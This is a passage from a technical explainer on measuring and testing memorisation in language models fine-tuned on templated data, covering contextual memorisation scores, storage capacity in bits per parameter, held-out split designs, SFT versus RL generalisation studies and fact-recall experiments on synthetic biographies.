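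The measure can badly understate a leak when two records contain the same private fact. If a customer's address appears in two invoices, a model trained without one can learn the address from the other and reproduce it equally well, so the score for each invoice will be near zero. An investigator who is worried about leaks of customers' information should therefore leave out all of a customer's records together.

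The comparison model also changes as it trains. Its loss on the record left out of its training first falls as it learns the template. That loss may later rise if the model overfits the records it does have, which happened with Zucchet and colleagues' models. The gap in loss between the two models may therefore grow partly because the comparison model is getting worse.

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, deal with this by holding the comparison model to its best result. They call the measure contextual memorisation:

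$$\text{mem}_{\text{ctx}}(x,e) = \frac{\min_{e'} L_{\text{out}}(x,e') - L_{\text{in}}(x,e)}{\min_{e'} L_{\text{out}}(x,e')}$$

$L_{\text{in}}(x,e)$ is the loss on record $x$ after $e$ epochs of training that included it, and $L_{\text{out}}$ is the loss on $x$ of a model trained without it. The score is zero until $L_{\text{in}}$ drops below the lowest value that $L_{\text{out}}$ reaches at any epoch. The paper's version of counterfactual memorisation instead compares the two losses at the same epoch.

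The five fields of the invented records from the previous section have a combined entropy of 34.5 nats. Suppose that after three epochs the model's loss on the fields of one training record is 20 nats. For a model trained without that record, the loss on the same fields fell to 34.5 nats in the first epoch but has since risen to 45. The counterfactual score is (45 − 20)/45, or 0.56, while the contextual score is (34.5 − 20)/34.5, or 0.42. The contextual score is never higher than the counterfactual score.

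Ghosh and colleagues compared these measures on strings from an artificial grammar, using Mistral-7B. The fixed cut-off counted a string as memorised once its loss fell below 0.2. By that measure, the most frequent of three strings was memorised first, after 6 epochs, and the others followed after 10 and 12. The counterfactual and contextual measures reversed the order. A frequent string shares more of its rules with other strings, so a model can predict it fairly well without training on it and takes longer to improve on that baseline. The order was different in another grammar, so the reversal isn't universal. But a fixed cut-off will tend to pick out the most formulaic records first, whereas someone looking for leaks wants to find the least formulaic ones first.

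Retraining takes a lot of compute even with shared subsets, so Ghosh and colleagues used an approximation instead. They replaced the loss on a string left out of training with the lowest loss on a different, unseen string of similar frequency. The approximation error was low for their grammars. The method should also suit templated data, where new records with equally common values are about equally hard to predict.

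Another shortcut is to use a model that somebody else trained on different data as the control. Ghosh and colleagues took 10,000 strings that earlier work had classed as memorised by Pythia-1B and tested them on OLMo-1B, which had a different training set. OLMo-1B reproduced 52% of them with at least 90% accuracy. They conclude that these strings are predictable from context. That seems right for the many strings that count upwards or repeat a phrase. It is less convincing for others, such as a Bible verse and a software licence, which were probably in both models' training data. Somebody else's model is a poor control unless its training data are known to exclude the text.

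### Bits stored, and how many will fit

If the loss on a record's slot values is below the entropy floor, the shortfall in bits estimates how much the model has stored about that record. This measure can detect partial storage that never appears in the model's output.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, demonstrated this on templated data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with a rank-4 adapter, for three passes, on questions about made-up personnel records. The ordinary questions came with the record that contained the answer, so the model only had to find the answer there. Tan and colleagues also added questions whose answers appeared only in the training targets. Some of these answers were random eight-digit identifiers, each containing 26.4 bits of information.

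The fine-tuned model answered every held-out reading question correctly. It had also stored an average of 4.5 bits about each identifier that appeared once in the training set, 18.9 bits about each that appeared 4 times, and 23.8 bits about each that appeared 16 times. At 4.5 bits, the model gives the right identifier a probability of roughly one in four million. This is more than twenty times chance, but no prompt is likely to produce the identifier, so a completion test would not detect the memorisation.

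A calculated floor goes wrong when the analyst misses a rule linking the fields. For ordinary training examples, Tan and colleagues compare the training set with held-out examples instead:

$$G = \sum_{x \in D_{\text{train}}} w(x) - \frac{|D_{\text{train}}|}{|D_{\text{held}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{held}}} w(x)$$

Here $w(x)$ is the number of bits by which fine-tuning shortened the encoding of the answer to $x$. Learning the template or a rule saves bits on both sets, so those savings cancel out. The remainder comes from storing training examples, or from one set happening to be easier. To separate these two causes, Tan and colleagues trained control adapters on other examples of the same task and calculated $G$ for them on the same two sets. On three-digit addition, $G$ was 215 bits for the adapter being tested and 22 bits for the controls. The difference is 193 bits over 2,000 examples, or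 about a tenth of a bit each, so the adapter had stored almost nothing about a typical sum.

An investigator could try to rule out copying by showing that the model lacks the capacity to store the records. Morris and colleagues measured this capacity by training small GPT-style models on random tokens, which contain no pattern to learn, and adding data until the total number of stored bits stopped rising. The models levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of training raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8. Allen-Zhu and Li found a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter for invented biographies, so *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) uses a range of 2 to 4. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives a much lower estimate, 0.78 bits per parameter, for its own family of models trained on random labels.

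Tan and colleagues found that LoRA stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trainable parameter on a very small model, compared with 3.95 when they trained all the weights. Rank-1 adapters on two Qwen2.5 models stored between 2.0 and 2.5 bits. These are lower bounds, because the totals were still rising when training stopped. How much an adapter stores depends on its placement as well as its size. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, an adapter on the feed-forward layers stored 2.27 bits per parameter, while one of about the same size on the attention layers stored 0.53.

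Limited capacity is almost never a good argument that a model fine-tuned on templates hasn't copied its training records. Tan and colleagues estimate that a rank-16 adapter on all the linear layers of a 7-billion-parameter model could hold about 80 million bits. 5,000 of the invented records, at just under 50 bits each, would take up about 250,000 bits.

### When copying starts

Slack and Al Moubayed tracked memorisation over up to eight epochs of fine-tuning, using at most 5,000 samples from each of several public datasets. Their models came from the Pythia, Llama and Mistral families and had between 1.4 and 70 billion parameters. The share of memorised samples rose steeply in the first few epochs, often well before validation perplexity reached its lowest value. Larger models memorised more. Without countermeasures, Pythia 2.8B memorised 12.2% of samples on average, and Llama3 70B memorised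 25.7%.

They calculated these figures on training samples only, so some of the matches may be template text. They note that memorisation was highest for medical text, questions and lists of names, which they describe as highly templated. But the early timing doesn't depend on these matches, because Ghosh and colleagues found the same with contextual memorisation, which discounts whatever a model could have predicted anyway. By the epoch with the lowest test loss, their models had memorised nearly all the training strings from an unpredictable grammar and a sizeable minority or more from a predictable one. Stopping training at the lowest held-out loss therefore doesn't guarantee that a model hasn't copied its training records.

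Slack and Al Moubayed also tested whether the n-gram score gives early warning of memorisation. They looked at each memorised sample's score one epoch before it became memorised. In most epochs, the median of these scores was clearly higher than the average for samples that were never memorised. The gap grew with model size and was widest for summarisation and instruction-following data. This is good evidence that samples tend to score higher shortly before they are memorised, but comparing a median with an average doesn't show how many samples a given cut-off would flag wrongly.

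They then stopped training once the average score over the training set passed 20. This cut memorisation to 5.5% for Pythia 2.8B and 11.6% for Llama3 70B, but it also lowered task performance by 7 to 8 points, which many users would not consider small. The threshold would be useless for the pump reports, because the template alone takes the score to 94. A user could instead calculate the score on the slot values only, or subtract the score on unseen records from the score on the training records.

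In 2023 Jeremy Howard and Jonathan Whitaker of fast.ai, a research and teaching group, published loss curves from fine-tuning models on multiple-choice science questions. The training loss dropped in a step at each change of epoch and stayed fairly flat in between, and they suggested that the models were learning from a single exposure to each question. Such a step is informative even on templated data, because the last batch of the first epoch and the first batch of the second share a template and the weights barely change between them, but the model has trained before only on the records in the second of these batches. The step therefore roughly measures what the model retains about particular records after one exposure, but not whether it can use that information elsewhere.

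Kirchenbauer and colleagues built FictionalQA to study that question. They had GPT-4o invent events, write a structured fact sheet for each, and turn each sheet into documents in five styles, including news articles, encyclopedia entries and blog posts. They also generated questions about the documents and identified the ones GPT-4o could not answer without seeing the documents. They fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models on batches in which 5% of the texts were fictional and the rest came from the web.

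As the models trained repeatedly on the fictional documents, their training loss kept falling, while their loss on held-out documents fell at first and then rose. Larger models fitted the training documents faster. The strongest models eventually reproduced the last 50 tokens of every training document, but no model could do this for more than a tiny fraction of the held-out ones. Because the prose is so varied, an exact match is good evidence of copying. It is weaker evidence for pump reports, since a model that has learned only the template completes 70% of unseen ones. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues raised the share of fictional documents to 50% or 100%, the initial fall in held-out loss disappeared and the models went straight to verbatim memorisation.

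Models trained on the fact sheets, which list people, places and events in a regular layout, reached almost zero training loss very quickly, but their held-out loss hardly improved, and they gained less on multiple-choice questions than models trained on the documents. This was the most surprising result, because one might expect the regular layout to make the fact sheets the easiest source to learn from. Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that the conditions under which models memorise text verbatim may differ from those under which they memorise facts. They acknowledge that there were only about 100 fact sheets, so each was repeated much more often in training than the documents were, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the layout from that of the repetition. Scores also rose, by slightly less, on questions about events that the models had not trained on, so part of the gain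 came from something other than the facts.

### A short protocol

A team with a templated dataset can put these measures together at little cost, provided that it starts before training.

1. Set aside about 500 records from the same template as a control set. If a person, customer or machine appears in several records, keep all of them on the same side of the split. Add a few dozen records with random values to the training set, some once and some several times, as Tan and colleagues did.
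2. Choose the slots whose values a reader could not infer from the rest of the record, such as the date on which a pump stopped. Ignore the fixed wording.
3. After each epoch, give the model every record up to the chosen slot, including the pump number, and let it fill the slot greedily. Compare the proportion of exact matches in the training and control sets. If none of the 500 control records match, the true rate for unseen records is probably below 0.6%, and even a 5% rate in the training set is clear evidence of copying.
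4. Add up the loss on the slot values for each training record, subtract it from the lowest average that the control set reached at any epoch, and convert the difference to bits. Plot the results record by record.
5. Check the planted values in the same way. Their entropy is known exactly, so they show how many repetitions the model needs to store a value in this particular run.
6. If the difference between the two sets is small, train a second model on other records from the same template and repeat the comparison. A difference that appears in the second model too comes from the split and not from copying.

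## Held-out tests that a memorised template cannot pass

A control set of unseen records from the same template can show whether a model has copied its training records. It is a poor test of whether the model has learned anything else, because a model that knows only the template does well on it. If the training loss and the held-out loss fall together, that shows only that the model has generalised across the template's wording and value pools.

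### What a random split misses

Text-to-SQL systems turn a question in English into a query in SQL, the standard language for searching databases. Researchers usually divided the data by question, so that no question appeared in both the training set and the test set. But Finegan-Dollak, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology*, pointed out that many different questions need the same query. Their dataset of students' questions about university courses has 4,570 questions but only 211 distinct queries once variables replace the names and numbers. With a split by question, many test queries also occur in the training set, with a different course or lecturer filled in.

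To show how much this matters, they built a baseline that can't write a new query and only picks a query template from the training set and copies words from the question into its slots. It was still competitive with earlier systems on several datasets. They then proposed keeping each distinct query and all its questions on one side of the split. The baseline is bound to fail that test, and the best systems of the time struggled with it too.

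A similar baseline is easy to build for any templated fine-tune. The water company could shuffle the pump numbers among its reports and train a second model on the shuffled reports, much as Ye and colleagues shuffled requests and responses. The second model would learn the wording and the value pools but nothing true about any pump. If it scores as well as the real model on some test, that test can't show that the real model has learned facts about individual pumps.

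People disagree about how strict the split should be. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) masks the names of tables and columns as well as the values, so that two queries with the same structure can't end up on opposite sides of the split. *EHRSQL* (2023), a benchmark of questions about hospital records, uses a far more lenient split, in which every question template appears in the training, validation and test sets and only the paraphrases differ. That is reasonable if the templates cover everything hospital staff will ask. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues likewise accept a split by question when the dataset covers everything users might want to know.

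### A ladder of splits

The table lists five things a test can hold out, roughly in order of how far the test moves from the training data.

| Held out | Example | What a pass rules out |
|---|---|---|
| New records | Reports on 500 pumps chosen at random | The model has only stored its training records |
| New slot values | Every record containing one of 100 part numbers | The model has only stored which training values go together |
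| New pairings of fact and template | A pump from the maintenance reports, in the wording of a parts order | The model can produce a fact only in the sentence it came in |
| New templates | The same pump, in wording that no training text used | The model can produce facts only in its training wordings |
| Changed rules | A prompt that makes code 1 mean a blown fuse, when it meant a worn seal throughout training | The model applies the training convention whatever the prompt says |

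In the variant of the worked example where the fourth field determines the fifth, the loss on new records can show that the model has learned a rule as well as a template. But the fourth field has only 1,000 possible values, so 5,000 training records contain nearly all of them, and the model may have stored the pairs instead of learning a rule. Holding out 100 values of the fourth field from training distinguishes the two, but only if there is a pattern to find. No model could pass if someone assigned the supplier codes arbitrarily.

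Holding out whole records can't test whether a model knows its facts, because the model can't learn from the other reports why an unseen pump stopped. The model has to be trained on the fact, then tested on it in different wording. This takes at least two templates, with some facts appearing in only one of them during training. The most familiar way to change the wording is to ask a question, but a second kind of document also works.

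A test on new templates is stronger when it uses more wordings and more varied ones. In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) train on questions about 1,000 invented people in two wordings and test on two others. Passing with two new wordings is encouraging, but it would mean less if they closely resembled the training wordings.

### Known facts in unfamiliar templates

Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Facts in Stats*, built a small artificial language to study new pairings. Each text is 50 tokens long. Two tokens form a fact, a source and a target that always go together, like a pump and its station. The other 48 are filler drawn from three generic tokens by a Markov chain, a random process in which each token depends only on the one before it. A template consists of a Markov chain and two positions, one in each half of the text, for the source and the target. It has a characteristic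 pattern but, unlike the pump template, no fixed wording.

Ten templates and 100 facts make 1,000 possible pairings. An exposure matrix, with a row for each template and a column for each fact, records which pairings occur in training. The diversity level is the share of templates in which each fact appears. At 0.1, every fact appears in one template and the other nine are left for testing, while at 0.9 it appears in nine. Each fact and each template occurs about equally often at every level, so differences in the results can't come from repetition.

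Behnia and colleagues trained four-layer transformers from random weights for 30,000 steps. They gave each model the first half of a text, including the source, and had it write the second half. They scored whether the only fact token in the continuation was the right target, whether fact and filler tokens were in the right places, and how much the model's predictions for the filler differed from the template's Markov chain.

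On pairings from the training set, the models eventually reached perfect scores at every diversity level. On the other pairings, the outcome at low diversity depended on what differed between templates:

| Difference between templates | Recall of facts | Filler statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Markov chain only | Slightly delayed | Worsen with long training |
| Positions only | Fails | Unaffected |
| Both | Fails | Worsen with long training |

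Recall failed at diversity levels of 0.1 and 0.2, so two templates per fact were not enough. When all templates put the target in the same place, the fixed position gave the models a strong cue, so they needed less variety. The filler statistics were also damaged at levels below 0.3, which is more surprising because the models had trained on every template at length. A model trained with too little variety can therefore fail to write properly in a familiar template just because the template contains an unfamiliar fact.

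Behnia and colleagues also made a harder test by combining the Markov chain of one template with the positions of another. The pattern across diversity levels was much the same, but the scores were lower, and they fell most on the filler statistics.

The more templates a fact appeared in, the longer the models had to train before they could recall it, even in pairings they had trained on. After 3,000 steps, recall on new pairings was best at intermediate diversity. By 16,000 steps the high-diversity models had caught up, while those at the lowest levels still failed unless the positions were fixed. A team can tell whether a model has had too little variety or too little training by comparing its recall on trained and untrained pairings. A model that does well only on trained pairings needs more variety, while one that does badly on both probably needs more training.

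### Swapping layers between models

The low-diversity models were large enough to do better. Weights that handle every pairing correctly also minimise the training loss at every diversity level, so training could have reached them, and nobody could tell from the loss that it hadn't. To find out which parts of the network were responsible, Behnia and colleagues moved parts from one model to another. The embedding layer turns each token into a list of numbers, attention determines which earlier tokens the model draws on, and the unembedding layer turns the final numbers into a score for every possible next token.

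They took a model trained at diversity 0.1, froze everything except the unembedding layer, and retrained that layer from scratch on data at diversity 0.9. Performance on new pairings hardly improved, so the representations reaching that layer must already have been poor. They then froze everything except the unembedding layer in a high-diversity model and retrained that layer on data at diversity 0.1. This model handled new pairings perfectly, but performance dropped when they let the other layers train on the same data too.

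In another set of experiments, they trained models at diversity 0.1 with some parts copied from the high-diversity model and held fixed. The templates differed in both Markov chain and positions. Copying either the embeddings or the attention patterns gave near-perfect positions and much better filler statistics, but recall still failed. Copying the unembedding layer alone didn't restore recall either, and recall improved only when they copied that layer together with the embeddings or the attention patterns. Copying the unembedding layer also removed the slowdown at high diversity, which suggests that training this layer takes the extra time.

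This diagnoses the problem but does not fix it, because the copied parts come from a model already trained on diverse data. LoRA usually leaves the embedding and unembedding layers as they were after pretraining. Those layers were trained on very diverse text, so keeping them might give a templated fine-tune some protection. This should be tested before anyone relies on it, because the toy model's good embedding and unembedding layers came from training on the same facts used in the test.

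A model with four layers, 203 tokens and 100 facts is much simpler than a fine-tuned language model. Its facts are pairs of single tokens with no stated relation between them, and it starts with no knowledge of language. Models with one layer and with ten failed at recall in the same way at the lowest diversity, so depth alone doesn't solve the problem. But the diversity levels at which recall fails (one or two templates out of ten) probably won't be the same for real text. The evidence better supports the conclusion that perfect scores on trained pairings don't predict scores on new ones.

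Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues found something similar in pretrained models (*Learning the Wrong Lessons*, 2025). They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 examples linking a subject to an object, such as a place to its country. Each type of relation had its own grammatical pattern. The instruction-tuned models gave the right object 92 to 94% of the time with the usual pattern, but only 40 to 51% of the time with a pattern borrowed from another relation, where the largest model did no better than the smallest.

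Some of this drop is hard to avoid. Shaib and colleagues used neutral wording, such as "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", so that the words would give no hint of the relation. That left the pattern as one of the few clues to the expected object, and the test replaced it with a misleading pattern. Their antonym test is more telling. They kept the usual pattern but replaced key words with their opposites, and the models still gave the original object at least 90% of the time. When the wording had the same meaning but a different structure, accuracy was 53% for the smallest model and 84% for the largest, so size did help with new templates.

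### Does supervised fine-tuning memorise?

The fine-tuning discussed so far, in which a model learns to predict given answers, is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), whose title became a slogan, compared the two with a changed-rules test.

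One of their tasks is a card game in which the model must combine the values of four cards to make 24. The prompt states what the face cards are worth. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other task is navigating city streets, where the model gave compass directions such as "north" in training and had to use relative ones such as "left" in the test. Both tasks had a text version and an image version. Chu and colleagues started from the same Llama-3.2-Vision-11B checkpoint, which had already had some supervised fine-tuning, and continued training with one method or the other, using equal computation for each. The table shows games won in the card task and correct steps in the navigation task, both under the changed rules.

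| Task | Start | After more supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The collapse under supervised fine-tuning is much more striking than the gain under reinforcement learning, which is only about three points for the cards. But the evidence doesn't justify the word "memorizes". Chu and colleagues define memorisation as the ability to produce near-exact copies of training examples, and changing a rule doesn't test for that. A model that had learned to play the game perfectly with face cards worth 10, without storing a single hand, would fail in the same way if it ignored the new rule. Reinforcement learning failed when Chu and colleagues applied it directly to the base model, which didn't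 follow instructions well enough to earn rewards. It also couldn't rescue a checkpoint that had already had too much supervised fine-tuning.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, blame the fixed prompt, because a model can lower its loss without reading instructions that are the same in every training example. They tested this on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. After training on the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", Qwen2.5-7B solved 98% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles but none when the prompt renamed the commands as numbers, letters or symbols.

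They then gave Qwen the renamed commands but scored its answers by the old ones, and it solved 93% of the puzzles. The model could still play Sokoban but was ignoring the part of the prompt that had never changed during fine-tuning. Anyone who trains with a fixed instruction can easily run the same test. For the sentiment prompt with answers P and N, they would swap the two letters in the instructions and score the replies both ways.

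When Lin and colleagues gave the four commands random new names in every training example, Qwen solved between 84% and 92% of the puzzles with unfamiliar names. The card game was less straightforward. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

| Training | Face cards worth 10 | Worth 5 | Worth 11, 12 and 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only, fixed prompt | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Answers only, varied prompts | 82% | 64% | 6% |
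| Worked reasoning, fixed prompt | 96% | 91% | 86% |
| Worked reasoning, varied prompts | 97% | 93% | 89% |
| Reinforcement learning | 92% | 87% | 76% |

Varying the prompt trained the model to use the rule in the prompt, but it still failed when the rule included numbers above 10, which never occurred in its training data. Because it passed a test of changed rules but failed one of new slot values, passing one rung of the ladder doesn't guarantee passing those below it. Chu and colleagues also tested the rule in the last column, so the fixed prompt explains only part of their result. In this game, worked reasoning made far more difference. In Sokoban, by contrast, Llama trained on worked reasoning with a fixed prompt solved only 21% to 43% of the puzzles with renamed commands, compared with at least 95% when the prompts also varied.

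Other details also weaken the case for supervised fine-tuning. The worked reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that had itself gone through reinforcement learning on each task. Lin and colleagues also picked each method's best checkpoint by its average score on the test conditions, which inflates every method's scores. Their reinforcement learning run with Llama solved only 43% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles, so it was a weak baseline on that task.

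*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) argues that the training objective is at fault rather than the data, because Chu and colleagues saw the same failures when the training solutions contained errors. But adding errors changes the quality of the answers and leaves the rule in the prompt fixed, so this result doesn't rebut Lin and colleagues.

Later experiments have mostly tested transfer to other subjects. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. After one epoch they saw large gains in mathematics and little or nothing elsewhere, as earlier critics had reported. Over eight epochs, scores on several other subjects dipped and then rose above the starting point. The score on a coding benchmark rose from 37.5% to 55.1%, and the score on a test of graduate-level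 science rose from 44.1% to 63.3%.

Repetition helped, which counts against the idea that repeated passes only produce memorisation. With the number of training steps held equal, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave a score of 59.9% on the science test, compared with 46.8% for one pass over 20,000. But the same recipe gave a 1.7-billion-parameter model little or no benefit, and it made the larger models more likely to answer harmful requests. Ren and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on the same problems for the same number of updates. It did worse than supervised fine-tuning on all five reasoning benchmarks, though they had not matched the total computation.

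Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, noticed that most comparisons give reinforcement learning more data. It trains on several attempts by the model at each problem, while supervised fine-tuning usually gets a single solution. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve benchmarks outside mathematics. Reinforcement learning raised the average from 33.8 to 43.8, and supervised fine-tuning with one correct solution per problem fell short of that. Supervised fine-tuning came close when it had as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had used, about 39,000. Adding about 98,000 incorrect attempts, to match the total used in reinforcement learning, closed the gap. Supervised fine-tuning did better than reinforcement learning when 90% of the solutions came from the model trained with reinforcement learning and 10% from the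 larger Qwen3-14B. As with Lin and colleagues, getting that data required running reinforcement learning first.

Reinforcement learning still does better than supervised fine-tuning in some settings, such as legal translation, where *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) found it consistently better. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that poor generalisation after supervised fine-tuning may come from unfavourable training conditions rather than an inherent inability. That seems right, but templated datasets commonly combine one fixed instruction with short answers and no reasoning, and supervised fine-tuning failed under those conditions for Lin and colleagues.

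### Shortcuts that happen to work

Templated data often contain accidental, or spurious, correlations. Suppose every stoppage at Thornby in the water company's records was due to a worn seal. A model could then predict the cause from the station alone, and it would still do well on a random test split, since those records contain the same coincidence. To detect reliance on this shortcut, a test needs records in which it gives the wrong answer.

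*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) introduced HANS, a well-known test of this kind in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. In ordinary training data, a second sentence made up entirely of words from the first usually follows from it, so models learn to rely on the overlap. HANS includes pairs with the same overlap where the second sentence does not follow. For example, "The engineer called the inspector" does not follow from "The engineer was called by the inspector".

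Models did well on HANS after training on extra examples with the same structure. But HANS is generated from templates, in thirty categories, so the models might only have memorised the templates. To check this, the researchers trained models again with some categories withheld and tested them on those categories. What the models had learned transferred to some of the withheld categories but not to others.

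Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, expected that training on text written by a language model would make this shortcut worse, raising scores on the ordinary test while lowering them on HANS. They had a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B write new sentence pairs, then trained classifiers further on up to 73,080 of them. The classifiers had six different starting points, from no earlier task training to about 392,000 examples, and only those that started with 20,000 examples clearly showed the predicted pattern. In most settings, HANS scores were lower after training on synthetic data than after training on the same amount of original data, but the gap was smaller than they had expected.

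The likely reason is that the synthetic data hardly strengthened the correlation. Pairs with complete word overlap were more common in it, but the second sentence followed from the first in about 92% of them, compared with 90% of such pairs in the original data. When Zhang and Pavlick selected synthetic pairs so that overlap matched the label perfectly, accuracy on the HANS examples that contradict the shortcut dropped towards zero. Someone worried about a generated dataset can measure such correlations before training with very little effort.

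*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) varied the strength of the correlation by planting a shortcut in either 10% or 90% of the training examples, then tested on a wider range of questions. It compared supervised fine-tuning with methods that learn from pairs of better and worse answers, including direct preference optimisation (DPO). The table gives some of the results, averaged over three Llama models.

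| Planted pattern | Supervised, 10% | Supervised, 90% | DPO, 10% | DPO, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on a document: the preferred reply is always "no answer" | 46.5% | 10.8% | 30.9% | 28.4% |
| Questions on a document: the answer is never near the start | 43.9% | 32.0% | 30.5% | 30.1% |
| Questions on a document: the right answer contains a date | 39.9% | 42.3% | 31.1% | 30.2% |
| Arithmetic: every answer lies between 1 and 5 | 53.8% | 64.3% | 78.7% | 77.9% |

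Supervised fine-tuning did much worse when nearly all the training replies were the same, which is close to an extreme template. Elsewhere the stronger pattern did less damage, and accuracy rose by more than ten points in arithmetic. The altered arithmetic problems contain an extra division to bring the answer into range, and this may have given the model useful practice.

These averages can't show whether the models ignored the shortcuts, because in most of the test questions the shortcut doesn't conflict with the right answer. A model could strongly favour answers with dates and still be right whenever the correct answer contains one. The water company can avoid this problem by writing a few dozen test reports in which the rest of the report makes clear that a Thornby pump stopped for another reason, and counting how often the model still gives the seal as the cause.

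## Whether memorised facts can be used outside their training sentences

A model may complete every pump report correctly and still be unable to answer when asked what went wrong with pump 4417. The toy models trained with too little variety had a similar problem, in that they couldn't recall a fact in a template that had never contained it. Experiments with English sentences and questions have found the same failure and some conditions under which it goes away.

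### Biographies first, questions later

In 2023, before they measured how many bits a model can store, Allen-Zhu and Li ran the experiment that later work builds on. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and employer's city. A script wrote each person a six-sentence biography, with one sentence per attribute, always in the same order. It picked each sentence from about 50 templates.

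They trained a small GPT-2-style model of 124 million parameters on these biographies from random weights, going through them about 540 times. Then they fine-tuned it on questions such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" for half of the people and tested it on the same questions about the other half. The model had trained on everyone's biography, so it would pass this test if it could look up an attribute from a name. An answer counted as correct only if it matched exactly.

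By the end of the first stage, the model predicted the first token of each attribute in the biographies with more than 99% accuracy. When Allen-Zhu and Li then fine-tuned all its weights on questions about half of the people, it also learned nearly all of those answers. But the best fine-tuned model answered only 9.7% of the questions about the other half correctly. A 682-million-parameter model trained on 1,350 passes through the biographies also failed on that half, at every LoRA rank tested.

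The result changed when each person had more than one version of their biography:

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, with its sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| The same six sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, all in the standard order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |

The number of training steps was the same in every row, so a person with five biographies appeared about as often as a person with one, but each version appeared only a fifth as often. Changing the order of the facts helped more than changing the wording, which is surprising if the problem is seen as a model relying on particular phrases. A single shuffle made results slightly worse, so the benefit comes from giving the same person's facts in several orders.

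The dataset behind the 9.7% figure had about 50 templates for each sentence, far more variety than most templated fine-tunes have, but it contained only one version of each person's biography. A dataset's total number of templates is therefore a poor guide to whether its facts will be usable. It is better to count how many versions of each fact the model trains on.

Allen-Zhu and Li found another fix, which they call mixed training. They trained a new model from the start on everyone's biographies together with the questions about half of the people. With only one biography per person, it answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half. With more natural biographies written by the language model Llama, it answered 77.7%. This took a lot of questions, which made up 80% of the training tokens. The model first learned the answers for the people with questions, then those people's biographies,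 and only later began to answer questions about everyone else. *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2025) suggests that mixed training works because statements and questions then update a larger set of shared parameters, and the model comes to represent a fact in the same way in either format.

### Where the attributes are stored

To find out why the order mattered, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes on models that had not yet been trained on questions. They froze each network, except for a small trainable change to its embedding layer, and gave it a biography. Just before each attribute, they took the last layer's activations and trained a linear classifier to predict all six attributes from them.

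With one biography per person, the probe for the employer was right 1% to 2% of the time at every point before the sentence about the employer, no better than guessing the most common answer. Its accuracy jumped to 99.5% just before the employer's name. With five shuffled wordings, the probe was 99.9% accurate at the earliest point, where the model had read the person's name but none of the attributes.

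A further probe used an input containing only the person's name. Its accuracy closely tracked the share of questions that the model could answer after fine-tuning. This makes sense because a question supplies little besides the name. If the employer becomes readable only after the birth date, university and degree subject have appeared in the text, the model cannot retrieve it from a question that omits them.

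Allen-Zhu and Li describe the single-biography model as following a flawed logic, in which someone who was born on a certain day and went to a certain university must work for Meta. The training loss does not discourage this, because the four earlier sentences are always present when the model predicts the employer in the fifth. Linking the employer to all of them therefore lowers the loss as much as linking it to the name. Shuffling the sentences makes the other facts an unreliable cue, because the employer sometimes comes first, with only the name before it.

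The results by attribute fit this account. The single-biography model got 33% of birth dates right, which accounts for 5.5 points of its 9.7% average. Birth date was the only attribute that always came straight after the name. In another dataset, the sentences were shuffled, but the employer always came before the employer's city. The model predicted the city much better after reading the employer, even with two wordings per person.

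The water company's reports have the same weakness. Each one gives the pump number, the station, the date and then the cause, so a model may link "a worn seal" to the combination of Thornby and 3 May 2021. The station comes straight after the pump number, so it should be easier to retrieve from the number than the cause is. The company could check this by asking for the cause twice, once with only the pump number and once with the number, station and date. If the model can answer only the longer question, it has stored the cause but linked it to the station and date instead of the pump number.

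### What carries over to fine-tuning

These models were trained from random weights and learned the facts before fine-tuning, which only taught them to answer questions. The water company starts with an instruction-tuned model that can already answer questions, so its fine-tuning has to teach the facts. The biography stage is therefore the better comparison for fine-tuning on pump reports. The company also makes three passes over its data rather than hundreds, so the model may not store some of the facts at all.

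Allen-Zhu and Li partly reproduced an advantage of pretrained models by adding another 100,000 people, whom they called celebrities, with five shuffled wordings of each biography. The original people still had one shuffled biography each. After fine-tuning on questions about the celebrities only, the model's accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, though their biographies had not changed. When Llama wrote the biographies, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. A model that learns to store facts under some people's names seems able to do the same for other people.

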